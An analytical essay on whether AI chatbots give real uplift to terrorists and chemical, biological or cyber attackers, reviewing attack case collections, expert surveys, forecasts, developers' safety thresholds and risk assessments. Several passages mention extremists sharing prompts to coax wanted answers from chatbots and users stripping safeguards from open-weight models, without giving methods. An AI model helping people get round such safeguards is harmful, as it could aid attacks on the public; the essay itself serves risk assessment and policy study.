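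AI might also have changed how long he took. If a chatbot reduced several years of preparation to several months, fewer people would lose interest along the way, and more might think the project worth starting. The 22 July Commission, Norway's official inquiry, found that the authorities could have prevented or interrupted the attacks. A faster attacker would have given them less time to notice and stop him, though any conversations he had with a commercial chatbot might have been another clue.

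Nine tenths of the deaths in Breivik's attacks came from the shooting, which required no chemistry. Even if he had learned everything about the bomb from a chatbot, that help would not have contributed directly to those deaths.

### Counting the cases

Tech Against Terrorism, which also built the terrorism benchmark, tracks public cases in which AI served as an operational assistant in a real plot or attack. By July 2026 it had recorded more than 30 cases, involving at least 11 different AI tools and linked to more than 70 deaths, according to Deutscher Präventionstag (2026), a German crime-prevention organisation.

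A death can be linked to AI without being caused by it. If an attacker asked a chatbot one question and then killed ten people, all ten deaths would be linked to AI, even if the answer made no difference. Even if all 70 deaths had happened in 2025, they would be about 1.3% of the terrorism deaths that the Institute for Economics and Peace counted that year. The true number of attacks involving AI is certainly higher than the number of public cases, but nobody knows by how much.

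*AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025* (Broekaert and Webber, 2025) describes a second collection, summarised in *Small Wars Journal*, of plots and attacks in 2025 in which the perpetrators used AI for operational planning. It therefore excludes groups that used AI only to make propaganda. Broekaert and Webber found that AI helped the perpetrators in three ways: learning about a subject, picturing the planned attack, and refining tactics through a personalised conversation.

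These uses differ greatly in how much they could help an attacker. Learning from a chatbot replaces a search engine or a manual. A personalised conversation replaces an experienced adviser, whom a lone attacker may not have. Using a chatbot to picture the attack adds no practical ability, though it might strengthen someone's resolve. For example, the man suspected of starting the Palisades fire in California had used ChatGPT to generate images of burning cities, according to *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?*

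In May 2025, a 16-year-old stabbed three pupils at a school in Pirkkala, Finland, after using ChatGPT to draft his manifesto and prepare for the attack. In June 2025, police in New York arrested a man for throwing a homemade bomb onto subway tracks, and he said he had "used AI" to help make it. Wells (2025), in *Mapping Terrorist AI Use*, groups these two cases with the Las Vegas case and notes that it is unclear whether at least two of the three were terrorism. Uplift can't be estimated from a total that counts help with a manifesto the same as help with a bomb. It would be more useful to count cases by type of help, particularly if the count also recorded each attacker's training, accomplices and earlier preparations.

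### Chemical and toxin plots

None of these attacks involved a chemical weapon or a toxin. The closest known examples are the two toxin cases in Anthropic's misuse report, but those involved working scientists whom nobody has accused of planning an attack. So none of the plots documented here shows how far a chatbot could help a would-be poisoner get, or at which stage the person would get stuck.

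The absence of CBRN attacks from these collections is limited reassurance, because a large shift towards chemical weapons could have begun without appearing in them. CBRN weapons featured in only 0.2% of terrorist attacks between 1970 and 2019. At that rate, there would be a 94% chance of finding none among 30 cases. Even if people who use AI were ten times as likely as other attackers to choose such weapons, there would still be a 55% chance of finding none.

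Collections of terrorist plots are also a poor way to find poisoners. In Binder's data, the lone perpetrators of the deadliest attacks all had criminal motives. A similar person who used a chatbot today would probably be tried for murder, and researchers who track extremists might never hear of the case.

### Faster planning or new abilities?

In September 2025, Wells, a security consultant who formerly led research at the United Nations' counter-terrorism directorate, looked at the public cases. None seemed to involve a capability that the attacker would have struggled to get some other way. Wells found that terrorists had been slow to adopt AI and had mostly used it to improve things they were already doing.

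Organised criminals adopted AI faster than bombers did. According to Wells, it has helped them with fraud, fake identities and hacking, and its effects on those crimes are easier to see. Part of the reason may be that those crimes, unlike bombings, happen largely on computers.

Terrorists' usual caution about new weapons may also slow their use of chatbots for attacks, since chatbots sometimes invent facts and a mistake with explosives can injure or kill the person handling them. Terrorists have tended to adopt new communication technology quickly, but they prefer cheap, simple tools for attacks. On this view, AI makes their research and propaganda more efficient without making their attacks much more effective.

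Wells expected the number of cases to rise anyway, because more people now use chatbots for everyday tasks. If there were 100 plots a year, and plotters used chatbots in 10 of them in the first year and 60 in the third, the number of plots involving AI would rise sixfold, even if the chatbots helped nobody and the same number of attacks succeeded. Plotters' use of search engines must have grown in a similar way, and few people now consider it notable that a bomber used one.

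Broekaert and Webber take the increase more seriously. They see attackers turning to AI for operational knowledge they used to get from forums and messaging apps, and they want governments and companies to respond. But Broekaert doesn't assume that technology always favours the attacker. Broekaert and Clarke, writing about the Islamic State, question the conventional wisdom that extremists will nearly always adapt faster than the security services.

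The better evidence for a real change may come from organised groups. In interviews published by Cambridge University in July 2026, members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, said it had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to plan attacks, design explosive devices, fix weapons and improve its security. Researchers who studied the drones of an al-Qaeda affiliate in Mali also believe that the group used AI to help modify them. These groups have weapons, money and people with combat experience, so they are more likely than a lone teenager to be able to put a useful answer into practice.

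The members interviewed may exaggerate, and they can't say how well the group would have done without AI. Boko Haram was making bombs long before chatbots existed. But a group that keeps returning to AI for repairs probably finds it useful, and small savings could add up across many attacks. Collections of cases built from arrests and court papers in Western countries will mostly miss this kind of use.

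Supporters of extremist groups are also teaching one another to use chatbots. Yuri Neves and Emily Klein, of the counter-extremism organisation Moonshot, found Telegram channels where people shared prompts, discussed how to get the answers they wanted and split the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. Klein doesn't think there is necessarily evidence that AI is causing more people to become terrorists. She suspects that its effect may come earlier, when a chatbot agrees with someone's grievances and encourages them towards violence. If so, AI would increase the number of attempted attacks, which a study of bomb-making ability wouldn't measure.

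Rueben Dass, a Singapore-based researcher, compares chatbots with the "virtual planners" of earlier years, members of groups in conflict zones who coached attackers abroad over social media. Lone attackers now get some of that support from AI. A chatbot may be little better than a virtual planner, or even worse, but many lone attackers never had a planner. Dass expects more attacks that involve AI, but not necessarily more attacks overall or more successful ones.

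Terrorists' preference for cheap and simple tools could eventually weaken the sceptics' argument. An open-weight model with its safeguards removed costs little to use once it is set up, and no company can read the chats or cut off the user. As such models improve and run on ordinary computers, terrorists could adopt them without being any less cautious than usual.

So far, there is good evidence that attackers are using chatbots more widely, but little evidence that chatbots make them more capable. The sceptics have a strong case about the Las Vegas and Palm Springs bombings. Their case is weaker if they treat those attacks as typical of armed groups, or of attackers with the much stronger models released since.

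### Attacks that AI prevented or enabled

Researchers can't tell from public cases how many attacks AI has made possible, because they see only some of its effects. Suppose that 100 plotters use chatbots, and that 20 of them would carry out an attack without one. If AI makes no difference, 20 attacks happen. Now suppose that AI enables 10 of the other plotters to succeed, while refusals cause six of the original 20 to give up and chat records lead police to four more. There are still 20 attacks, 10 of which AI made possible, but a list of attacks involving AI would look much the same in both cases.

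The six who gave up would leave almost no trace. A company might have a record of the refusal, but it would rarely know whether the person was planning a bombing, researching a novel or asking out of boredom.

News reports might cover the four people whom police caught but leave out the role of the chats. Security agencies often don't release details of how a suspect used AI, and they have reason to keep quiet about a detection method that works. In the Las Vegas case, McMahill didn't think Livelsberger's questions could have raised an alarm beforehand, and the chats became evidence only after the explosion.

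The 10 whom AI enabled are the hardest to identify, because their chat logs could look just like those of someone who would have succeeded anyway. Livelsberger and Bartkus died, so nobody can ask them what they would have done without a chatbot, and a surviving attacker might not know or might lie. A defendant may have a motive to blame the AI, and the company that made it has an interest in saying the information was already public.

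Researchers could learn more by also collecting cases in which plotters didn't use AI, and comparing how far the two groups got. The comparison would be imperfect, since chatbot users may be younger or less experienced than other plotters, and police may find them more easily. Court cases also take months or years to become public, so the attackers studied would mostly have used models that were out of date by the time of the study.

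## What experts expect for each kind of weapon

None of the public plots in which attackers used AI involved a chemical weapon, and only Amazon's trial has tested AI help with one. When researchers can't run a realistic experiment, they can ask experts, who can draw on experience that isn't in public databases and think through a whole attack from planning to delivery, which no trial can safely test.

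Bajema and Zarka used one method for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, so their study allows a rough comparison of the three. Over a year, they read the literature, interviewed specialists, wrote a survey of about 150 questions and held a workshop to discuss the answers. The study covered the next five to ten years. Respondents saw only the sections that matched their expertise and interests, and could skip questions.

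| Weapon | Respondents per core question | Where they expected AI to help most | What they thought would still hold attackers back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 17 to 34 | Early research and finding information | Need for skilled chemists, facilities and safe handling |
| Biological | 29 to 53 | Early research, and automation for well-funded groups | Hands-on skill and the unpredictability of living things |
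| Nuclear | 20 to 42 | Simulation, design and efficiency | Nuclear material, secret design data and cost |

Bajema and Zarka sum up the answers by calling AI "an accelerator, not an equaliser", meaning they expect it to speed up people who could already do much of the work but not to bring everyone else up to their level.

### The people who answered

Bajema and Zarka favoured specialists who advise or support governments because they considered much of the published work speculative. The US Defense Threat Reduction Agency paid for the study, and most respondents came from the United States and its allies. These specialists probably know more than most people about how real weapons programmes succeed and fail. But their field has long focused on materials, equipment and export controls, so they may give physical barriers more weight than an AI engineer would. Some respondents had a background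 in AI, but Bajema and Zarka don't show whether this group answered differently.

The groups were small, especially for chemical weapons. If 12 of 17 chemical specialists agreed with a statement, the share among all such specialists could be from just under half to almost nine in ten. That range would hold only for a random sample, which this wasn't. Bajema and Zarka don't report how many people they invited, and they describe the answers with phrases such as "most" and "strong consensus" instead of giving percentages.

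Many of the findings are also about whether AI *can* help with something. Almost any source of information helps a little, so it is easy to agree that AI can, and people who agree may have very different amounts of help in mind.

### Chemical weapons

The chemical specialists agreed most strongly about research done on a computer. They thought AI could help predict the properties of chemicals, including their toxicity, if it had enough good data. Many pointed out that such tools already existed and were improving quickly. Chemical data is also easier to get than biological data, much of which private companies keep to themselves.

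Respondents were much more doubtful that AI could help with the physical work. They rejected the idea that it could automate most stages of production, and thought that turning a chemical into a weapon would still require expert chemists and suitable facilities. Chemistry is less automated than biology, partly because people have to supervise dangerous reactions. Respondents saw AI as useful for finding information and materials, but expected false answers and poor data to limit how much people could rely on it.

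The workshop participants expected AI to refine known kinds of chemical agent more than to create fundamentally new ones. They thought people with some training in chemistry would benefit most. In Amazon's trial, the model gave novices' chemical plans no technical uplift, which is consistent with this view, but the trial excluded the trained people the experts were most concerned about.

Participants also saw attackers' interest in chemical weapons shifting from large-scale military use towards sabotage, targeted killings and small terrorist attacks. If they are right, AI might increase the number of attempts more than the harm from each one. Terrorism databases would miss part of that increase.

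Bajema and Zarka conclude that AI brings "incremental gains" in chemical weapons. That seems a reasonable reading of their evidence, but it can't be turned into an estimate of risk because they don't report how many more people the experts thought would try, or how many more would succeed. The conclusion also depends on limits that may not last. If newer models have improved in chemistry as SecureBio found they had in biology, false answers are less of a barrier than the experts assumed.

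### Biological and nuclear weapons

Most respondents thought AI could help design biological weapons if it had good data, but they repeatedly warned that living things are "messy" and that a design still has to work in a laboratory. They saw automation as a major help in scaling up production, mainly for groups that could afford the equipment.

Other experts expect automation to matter more. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, reviewed emerging trends and reported that automated laboratories are removing the need for years of hands-on training. It thinks fully automated research may be possible within a decade. Bajema and Zarka looked at a similar period but concluded that physical skills would remain critical, because people need new practical skills to run the automated equipment. Both could be right about different users, since a company that rents out an automated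 laboratory can supply the skills its customers lack. But the company can also check what those customers are making.

Nuclear specialists expected the smallest change from AI. It might make an existing programme more efficient, but it can't produce nuclear material, and the most useful design information is secret. Bajema and Zarka were more worried about states using AI in early warning and targeting, where a mistake could escalate a crisis. That risk is serious but separate from the risk of AI helping an attacker get a weapon.

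### Planning and disinformation

For all three weapon types, respondents expected AI to affect planning, operational support and disinformation soonest, none of which requires AI to do laboratory work. They agreed most about disinformation, where they thought false messages could spread panic and make an emergency harder to manage.

Disinformation would mainly make an attack more harmful, whereas most trials measure whether an attacker can complete a task. A false report of an attack could also cause harm without any weapon if people believed it. The workshop participants thought a faked chemical attack might have more effect than some real ones. In their CSIS brief, Byman and Subrahmanian likewise rank propaganda among the most important terrorist uses of AI, and they expect the overall effects to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

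### Who gains most

Bajema and Zarka's interviewees expected well-resourced states to gain most, but their workshop tables show the greatest advantage for people with intermediate expertise, such as scientists who have never worked on weapons. One possible explanation is that a leading state programme has already solved many of the problems AI could help with, while a trained scientist still has gaps in their knowledge but understands enough to use AI's answers.

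The trials support the experts' low expectations for novices only in laboratory work. In Active Site's trial, AI did not help more novices complete the core tasks, which Bajema and Zarka's respondents would probably have predicted. But novices with AI were more than three times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks, and in RAND's hacking trial AI seemed to help novices more than technical participants. These results don't directly contradict the respondents, who were judging whole weapons programmes that involve a lot of physical work. No laboratory trial has yet tested the respondents' other expectation, that trained people gain more from AI.

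### Forecasts of a large epidemic

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, recruited 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters for *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. They estimated the risk of a deadly human-caused epidemic in 2028, then estimated what it would be if certain other things happened first. The median expert's estimate rose from 0.3% to 1.5% under conditions that included AI matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

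AI has probably met that condition. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 already outperformed most individual virologists on such questions. A team is harder to beat than an individual, but the best models are now much stronger than o3.

If AI had met all the conditions and the experts' forecasts were right, the risk would now be about 1.5% a year. A later survey of 77 people suggests that forecasters didn't raise their estimates that much. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report a median estimate of 0.3% for 2028, even though their question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The two surveys had different respondents, and AI may not have met the other conditions. The first group may also have overestimated how much a test score would reveal about real danger.

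Parry and colleagues could also check some of their respondents' judgement, because they had asked them to predict the result of Active Site's trial before it was known. The table shows how many novices the median respondent expected to complete the core tasks. Superforecasters are people with a strong record of accurate predictions.

| Group | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
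| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecasts were furthest from the result, mainly because they overestimated how easily beginners would learn the work, with or without AI. They expected AI to make success only about 1.3 times as likely, while the superforecasters expected it to double the chance of success. The groups were too small to establish who forecasts better, but the virologists' error is a reason to be cautious about any survey of specialists, who may have forgotten how hard their work is to learn. No one appears to have given chemists a similar test.

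Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again, having seen the trial's results and one another's forecasts. Their median estimate of the outbreak risk fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of the 65, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 kept them the same and nine raised them. In the first survey, a quarter of respondents put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. The range narrowed considerably in the second survey, but some people may simply have moved towards the group.

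Parry and colleagues then asked respondents to estimate the risk if a future trial found that novices had a 25% success rate with AI and 5% without it. The median estimate rose to 0.7%, a little more than double, even though AI would have made novices five times as likely to succeed. The smaller rise makes sense because the question also covered accidental releases from laboratories, and some attackers would already have the skills.

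Respondents didn't expect such a result soon. Their median forecast was that 7% of novices with AI would succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. They made those forecasts months before SecureBio showed how many novices had used designs that could never have succeeded. Respondents had overestimated the 2025 models and may have overcorrected when forecasting for newer ones.

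### Forecasts for cyberattacks

The closest equivalent for cyberattacks is Halstead and Righetti's survey on computer worms, in which the experts and forecasters expected the risk to rise three- to fivefold if AI gave many more hackers a rare ability. Other expert work on cyberattacks often produces scenarios or policy proposals instead of probabilities. Helgeland's *AI-Driven Cyberattack Risks* uses foresight methods, which combine expert opinion with written sources to describe plausible futures. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) brought together people from universities, industry and government to identify ways to reduce the risk. This kind of work can help people prepare, but it is hard to check against what later happens.

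Events soon show cyber forecasters where they were wrong, as happened with Halstead and Righetti's survey. Someone who forecasts a deliberate epidemic may never get comparable feedback. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisits earlier views after "Black October", a wave of disclosures of critical software flaws in October 2026, and describes it as the moment when AI's cyber risks started to materialise. These were disclosures rather than attacks, however, and Lambert thinks the strain on the people fixing the flaws may be a sign that the system is working.

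### Predictions about the first major attack

In October 2026, Harvard's Belfer Center published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, by Stephen Casper and three co-authors. In a pre-mortem, people assume that something has gone wrong and work out what could have caused it. Casper and his colleagues looked for mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments, and made nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major cyber, biological or chemical attack might happen.

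In *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, an interview with Pazzanese (2026), Casper expects a major attack to come in one of the three domains that AI companies and government institutes already worry about most. A major attack here means one that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The attacker would probably use either an open-weight model or a closed model with poor safeguards.

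The three domains could reach that threshold in different ways:

- **Cyber:** An attack could cause $1 billion in damage without killing anyone, as the two worms of 2017 show. But criminals and states carry out many of the most damaging attacks, and those would not count as terrorism.
- **Chemical:** Injuries could be enough. The Tokyo attack injured 5,500 people, and if about 1% of those injuries were serious, it would qualify.
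- **Biological:** The 31 attacks recorded from 1970 to 2018 killed nine people in total, so an attack with more than 50 deaths would be a clear break with that record.

The prediction about models is less informative than it appears because it rules out only a closed model with good safeguards, and after a major attack people would probably decide that the safeguards had been poor. To test it fairly, someone would have to judge each model's safeguards before an attack.

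The focus on three domains also leaves out the weapons that terrorists use most. An attack like Breivik's, if planned with AI, would pass the threshold for deaths but fall outside those domains. Juelich, one of the co-authors, describes in *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (2026) how Boko Haram has built AI into its combat and daily operations. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that AI companies should give conventional threats about as much importance as CBRN threats and hire terrorism experts to work on them.

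### How expert judgement goes wrong

Experts and officials have overestimated the threat from unconventional weapons before. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, fear of terrorists with such weapons preoccupied the US government and helped lead it to war in Iraq (Hummel, 2026, *Terrorists and Weapons of Mass Destruction*). In the years that followed, terrorists only experimented with crude versions that killed few people.

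The opposite mistake is to assume that the future will resemble the past. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, call this the Lucretius problem and argue that analysts can't assign a probability to a disaster they haven't imagined. They recommend developing catastrophic scenarios systematically before quantifying them. Bajema and Zarka chose to avoid speculative scenarios, which kept their respondents close to the evidence but made surprises easier to miss.

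*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) draws on 272 experts, far more than any of the weapons surveys. But its category for dangerous AI capabilities combines cyber operations, bioengineering and strategic manipulation, so ranking that category can't show which weapon worried the experts most.

The specialists in AI and biological weapons also form a small community. Righetti thanks Brent and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who disagree about tacit knowledge, as well as Ella Guest, who worked on RAND's early planning trial, and Bridget Williams, who co-wrote the later forecasting survey. Consulting both sides was sensible, but it means estimates from different organisations may not be independent. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) judges that more conflicts outside the great powers would probably raise the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism. It cites Brent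 and McKelvey when it warns that biological attacks could be worse than it assumes, so a reader who counts the two works as separate warnings would count some of the same evidence twice.

Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, proposes that the US government require insurers to price the most severe AI risks, as it already does for hypothetical terrorist attacks. Insurers would have to state their assumptions in money, which makes the assumptions easier to compare, but they would have little more data on biological attacks than anyone else.

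Surveys also go out of date while researchers are still analysing them. AI systems could make surveys cheap to repeat. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), these systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. But the most useful questions about weapons are conditional, such as how much the risk would rise if a new model helped novices in the laboratory, and the paper lists conditional questions among the remaining challenges. An AI forecaster would also have learned from much of the same published work as the human experts.

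## How developers and laws decide how much risk a model adds

A company with a finished model has to decide whether to release it and with what safeguards, even if experts still disagree about the risk. Most large developers now make this decision under a written safety policy. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve developers. One common element is a set of capability thresholds, which describe the abilities that would require the company to add protections or hold the model back.

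### What counts as a dangerous ability

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on July 8, has separate thresholds for known and novel chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the first if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree, obtain and use a known weapon that could cause a catastrophe. It crosses the second if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the world's leading specialists, of whom there may be only hundreds, to develop a new weapon at least as harmful as COVID-19.

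OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. A model reaches the High level for biology and chemistry if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats, according to the threshold quoted in the blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI measures this assistance against a baseline of unlimited access to the tools of 2021, and counts anyone with a basic relevant technical background as a novice. The Critical level covers models that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or make one without human help.

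Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Under version 3.0, from September 2025, a model reached the CBRN level if it would help people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. In April 2026, Google DeepMind added a lower tier, called Tracked Capability Levels, in some domains.

| Company | User assumed for known weapons | Baseline | Cyber threshold | Explosives threshold |
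|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Basic technical background | No date for known weapons; the best AI of 2023 for novel ones | None | None |
| OpenAI | Basic relevant technical background | Tools available in 2021 | Automating whole attacks, or finding and exploiting useful flaws | None |
| Google DeepMind | Low to medium resources | No date | Help with high-impact attacks on a severe scale | None |

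These thresholds leave a lot to each company's judgement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that OpenAI's wording doesn't specify whether a model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. If a million people have the relevant background, that could mean 100 new potential attackers or a million. The words "significantly" and "severe" in the other two policies are just as open to interpretation. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the new lower tier but notes that the framework still relies on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

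Companies sometimes act on a risk for which they have set no threshold. Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks, yet it restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability. OpenAI does have cyber thresholds. It rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High, but announced in August 2026 that it could no longer rule out Critical cyber capabilities.

These policies leave out ordinary explosives mainly because they cover only extreme harm. OpenAI's framework covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and OpenAI also considers whether the harm would be new. Anthropic reserves its policy for dangers such as existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems. An attack as deadly as Breivik's would fall outside both policies, even if the attacker planned it with a chatbot. The companies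 instead deal with bombs through usage rules and filters, which can stop a user but don't require the developer to show that a model adds little risk from explosives before releasing it.

### How Reflection assessed Beam

In November 2026, Reflection assessed its open-weight model Beam for biological, chemical and cyber risks and for loss of control, and rated it "Limited" in all four. The *Beam Model Technical Report* defines this rating as meaning that the model causes no material shift in the balance between attack and defence, and no material expansion of threats, "relative to comparable open-weight models".

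For biology, Reflection compared Beam with 12 other open-weight models. Beam came first on the test about human pathogens, but only one percentage point separated the top five. It came eighth on general molecular biology and eleventh on each of two computer-based design tasks. It refused 64.6% of high-risk biology requests, more than 11 of the other 12 models, but users can remove that safeguard.

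Reflection also ran a small trial in which twenty people without scientific backgrounds had five hours to plan laboratory work on a dangerous virus, ten using Beam and ten using Kimi K3. An expert scored the plans. Nine Beam users and eight Kimi K3 users scored zero. The average score was 0.4 points with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but most of the gap came from one Kimi K3 user who scored 56.

Everyone in this trial used AI, so it can't measure how much either model adds to a web search. Beam can't have raised the average in this sample by more than 0.4 points, because a score can't fall below zero. But if a model helps one novice in ten, a group of ten would include nobody it helps about a third of the time. The participants also had less training than the users in Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds, who have at least a basic technical background. Someone with a biology degree might have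 got much more out of the same five hours.

Reflection acknowledges that the result isn't statistically significant and treats it as one piece of evidence among several. It concludes that Beam's contribution to biological weapons capability is "immaterial relative to the open-weight baseline". The evidence supports that fairly well, since Beam did about as well as models that people could already download. The evidence doesn't show how much all of these models together have added to what an attacker could do with a search engine.

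The chemical assessment rests on less evidence. Beam scored 62.4% on WMDP-Chem, the multiple-choice quiz, where the other models ranged from 58.6% to 78.2%. Reflection also cites an outside evaluation, but it reports no human trial for chemistry. Reflection concludes that Beam's chemical knowledge is "at the level of general, publicly available science", but a quiz score can't establish that without a web-search comparison.

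### How Anthropic separated known and novel weapons

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, assesses both marginal and absolute risk for each threat. Anthropic defines marginal risk as the risk its models add beyond what other developers' models already pose. Absolute risk is the risk there would be if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. A model that matched its competitors could have a marginal risk near zero and a high absolute risk.

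Anthropic had previously assessed all CBRN weapons together. It narrowed its report to chemical and biological weapons because it thinks knowledge can speed up their development much more, while radiological and nuclear attackers mainly lack materials. But in Amazon's trial, only the radiological plans showed meaningful uplift. Anthropic's reasoning could still be right about actual attacks, because a better plan doesn't give an attacker the radioactive material.

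The report treats known and novel weapons as separate threats because they involve different attackers. For known weapons, Anthropic worries that AI could give individuals and small groups the abilities of experts. For novel ones, it worries about better-funded programmes that already have experts and could use AI as a team of world-class advisers. A novel weapon might do more damage than any natural pandemic, but someone would first have to mount a serious effort despite international bans, succeed, and then release the weapon on purpose or by accident, all of which are unlikely.

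Anthropic rated the risk from known weapons as "very low but not negligible" and the risk from novel weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty. Novel weapons are harder to make but got the higher rating because the two ratings rest on different arguments. Anthropic thought Claude Opus 4.6, its best model at the time, might already be able to help novices with known weapons, and it relied on filters to block that help. It expected a novice to need weeks or months of guidance, which is hard to get if the filters keep interrupting. For novel weapons, it relied on the model not being good enough to help.

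The main evidence on known weapons from tests with people came from an earlier model, Claude Opus 4. Participants had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Claude without its safeguards scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much. Every participant still made critical errors. Anthropic had set 2.8 times as the level that would require stronger protections. But the 63% score had a margin of error of 13 points, so the true ratio could have been from about 2 to 3, without counting any error in the internet-only group's score. Anthropic decided it couldn't rule out the danger and applied the protections anyway.

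Anthropic didn't repeat the trial with Opus 4.6. It reserves these expensive trials for weaker models, to check whether they are safe without the stronger protections. This is a cautious way to decide which models get filters, but it leaves the uplift from the strongest models unmeasured.

A risk assessment that relies on safeguards holds only if the safeguards are switched on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026, so the filters were off for these chats when Anthropic published its February ratings. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its next risk report, in August. According to a news item on the trading platform Webull, Anthropic found no evidence of misuse and now rates the risks from known and novel weapons as low. The rating for known weapons is higher than in February.

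The argument that models aren't good enough to help with novel weapons has weakened too. Anthropic judged that its later model Claude Mythos 5 fell below the novel-weapons threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

By then, Anthropic had revised the threshold, in May 2026, to track the threat more closely. The February version covered models that could significantly help expert-backed teams make weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. The current version lowers the required damage to roughly the level of COVID-19, but requires that the model be able to replace scarce specialists. This is easier to test than "significantly help", but a model can greatly speed up a team's work without replacing anyone on it. A model below the threshold may therefore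 still provide considerable uplift.

Extending the filters to novel weapons would hinder medical research, because much of the same science leads to medicines. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed from snake venom components that make blood pressure crash. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, its filters blocked almost all biology questions, including those from ordinary researchers.

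### When the baseline moves

Reflection compared Beam with the open-weight models of late 2026. The next developer can compare its model with a group that includes Beam, and the developer after that can use a slightly stronger one. The total risk can keep growing even if every comparison is honest and accurate.

Suppose that 1,000 people could carry out a certain attack without AI, and that developers treat any increase below 10% as immaterial. If a new model comes out every month and each one raises the number of capable people by 8% over the month before, about 2,500 people could carry out the attack after a year, and about 6,300 after two years. The number would have risen more than sixfold, even though no single model added a material risk by the developers' standard.

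The problem can also arise when models don't improve over time. If five companies release equally helpful models on the same day, each can correctly say that withdrawing its own would not reduce the risk, because attackers would use one of the other four. Together, though, the five models cause the whole increase in risk.

A fixed baseline avoids both problems. OpenAI's threshold compares each model with the tools of 2021, so a model released in 2026 faces the same test as one released in 2025, however many rivals have appeared. But a fixed baseline gets harder to test against as it ages, because researchers can't give a control group the internet of 2021, before search engines included AI answers. It also stops distinguishing between releases once every new model far exceeds it. A developer could avoid this by reporting two figures, one against the best model already available and one against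 a world without AI.

Anthropic's absolute rating is close to the second of these figures. Its policy requires it to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the marginal risk is small. If Anthropic thinks the industry-wide risk is high but wants to proceed partly because competitors pose the same risk, it must publish a comparison with those competitors, the benefits it expects and what it has done to warn the public. If the argument about competitors is a major reason for the decision, its board and an oversight trust must also approve. These rules make the argument harder to use casually, though Anthropic still judges for itself whether the industry-wide risk is high.

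### If an equal model is already available

Developers have a serious reply to the problem of the moving baseline, which is that withholding a model prevents harm only if attackers can't get something as good elsewhere. An attacker who could already run Kimi K3 would have lost little if Reflection had kept Beam private, but researchers and businesses would have lost a useful model. Anthropic argues more broadly that if one developer pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful developer will lose its chance to do safety research on the best models.

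For this reason, Anthropic no longer promises to follow its own recommendations for the whole industry regardless of what competitors do. But GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company still commits, whatever its rivals do, to its existing filters, access controls and security when a model reaches the chemical and biological thresholds. OpenAI allows itself to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable ones. It must announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's and judge that overall risk won't meaningfully increase.

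The reply depends on the two models being equal, and similar test scores don't show that they are. Reflection advertises Beam as needing three to four times less computing to run than many models of its class. If people who couldn't afford to run Kimi K3 can afford to run Beam, then Beam adds to what they can do even if it scores no higher. Reflection found no gain in accessibility, but the biology tests it describes measured knowledge, refusals and the quality of plans, not the cost of running the model.

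Safeguards also matter to the comparison. For an attacker who wants an unfiltered model, a closed model with good filters is a poor substitute, so its existence doesn't justify releasing an open-weight model with the same abilities. The argument that similar models already exist also can't justify releasing the first open-weight model to reach a new level of ability. Once that model is out, nobody can recall it, and every later developer can cite it to justify their own release, so the least cautious developer in effect sets the baseline for everyone else.

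### What the laws cover

Governments have written their own definitions of the harm that developers must assess. The table compares California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act as the legislature first passed it in June 2025, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

| Rule | Size of harm | Chemical and biological weapons | Cyberattacks | Ordinary explosives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
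| SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | Expert-level help with making or releasing them | Only if AI acts without meaningful human oversight | Only if AI itself commits the crime |
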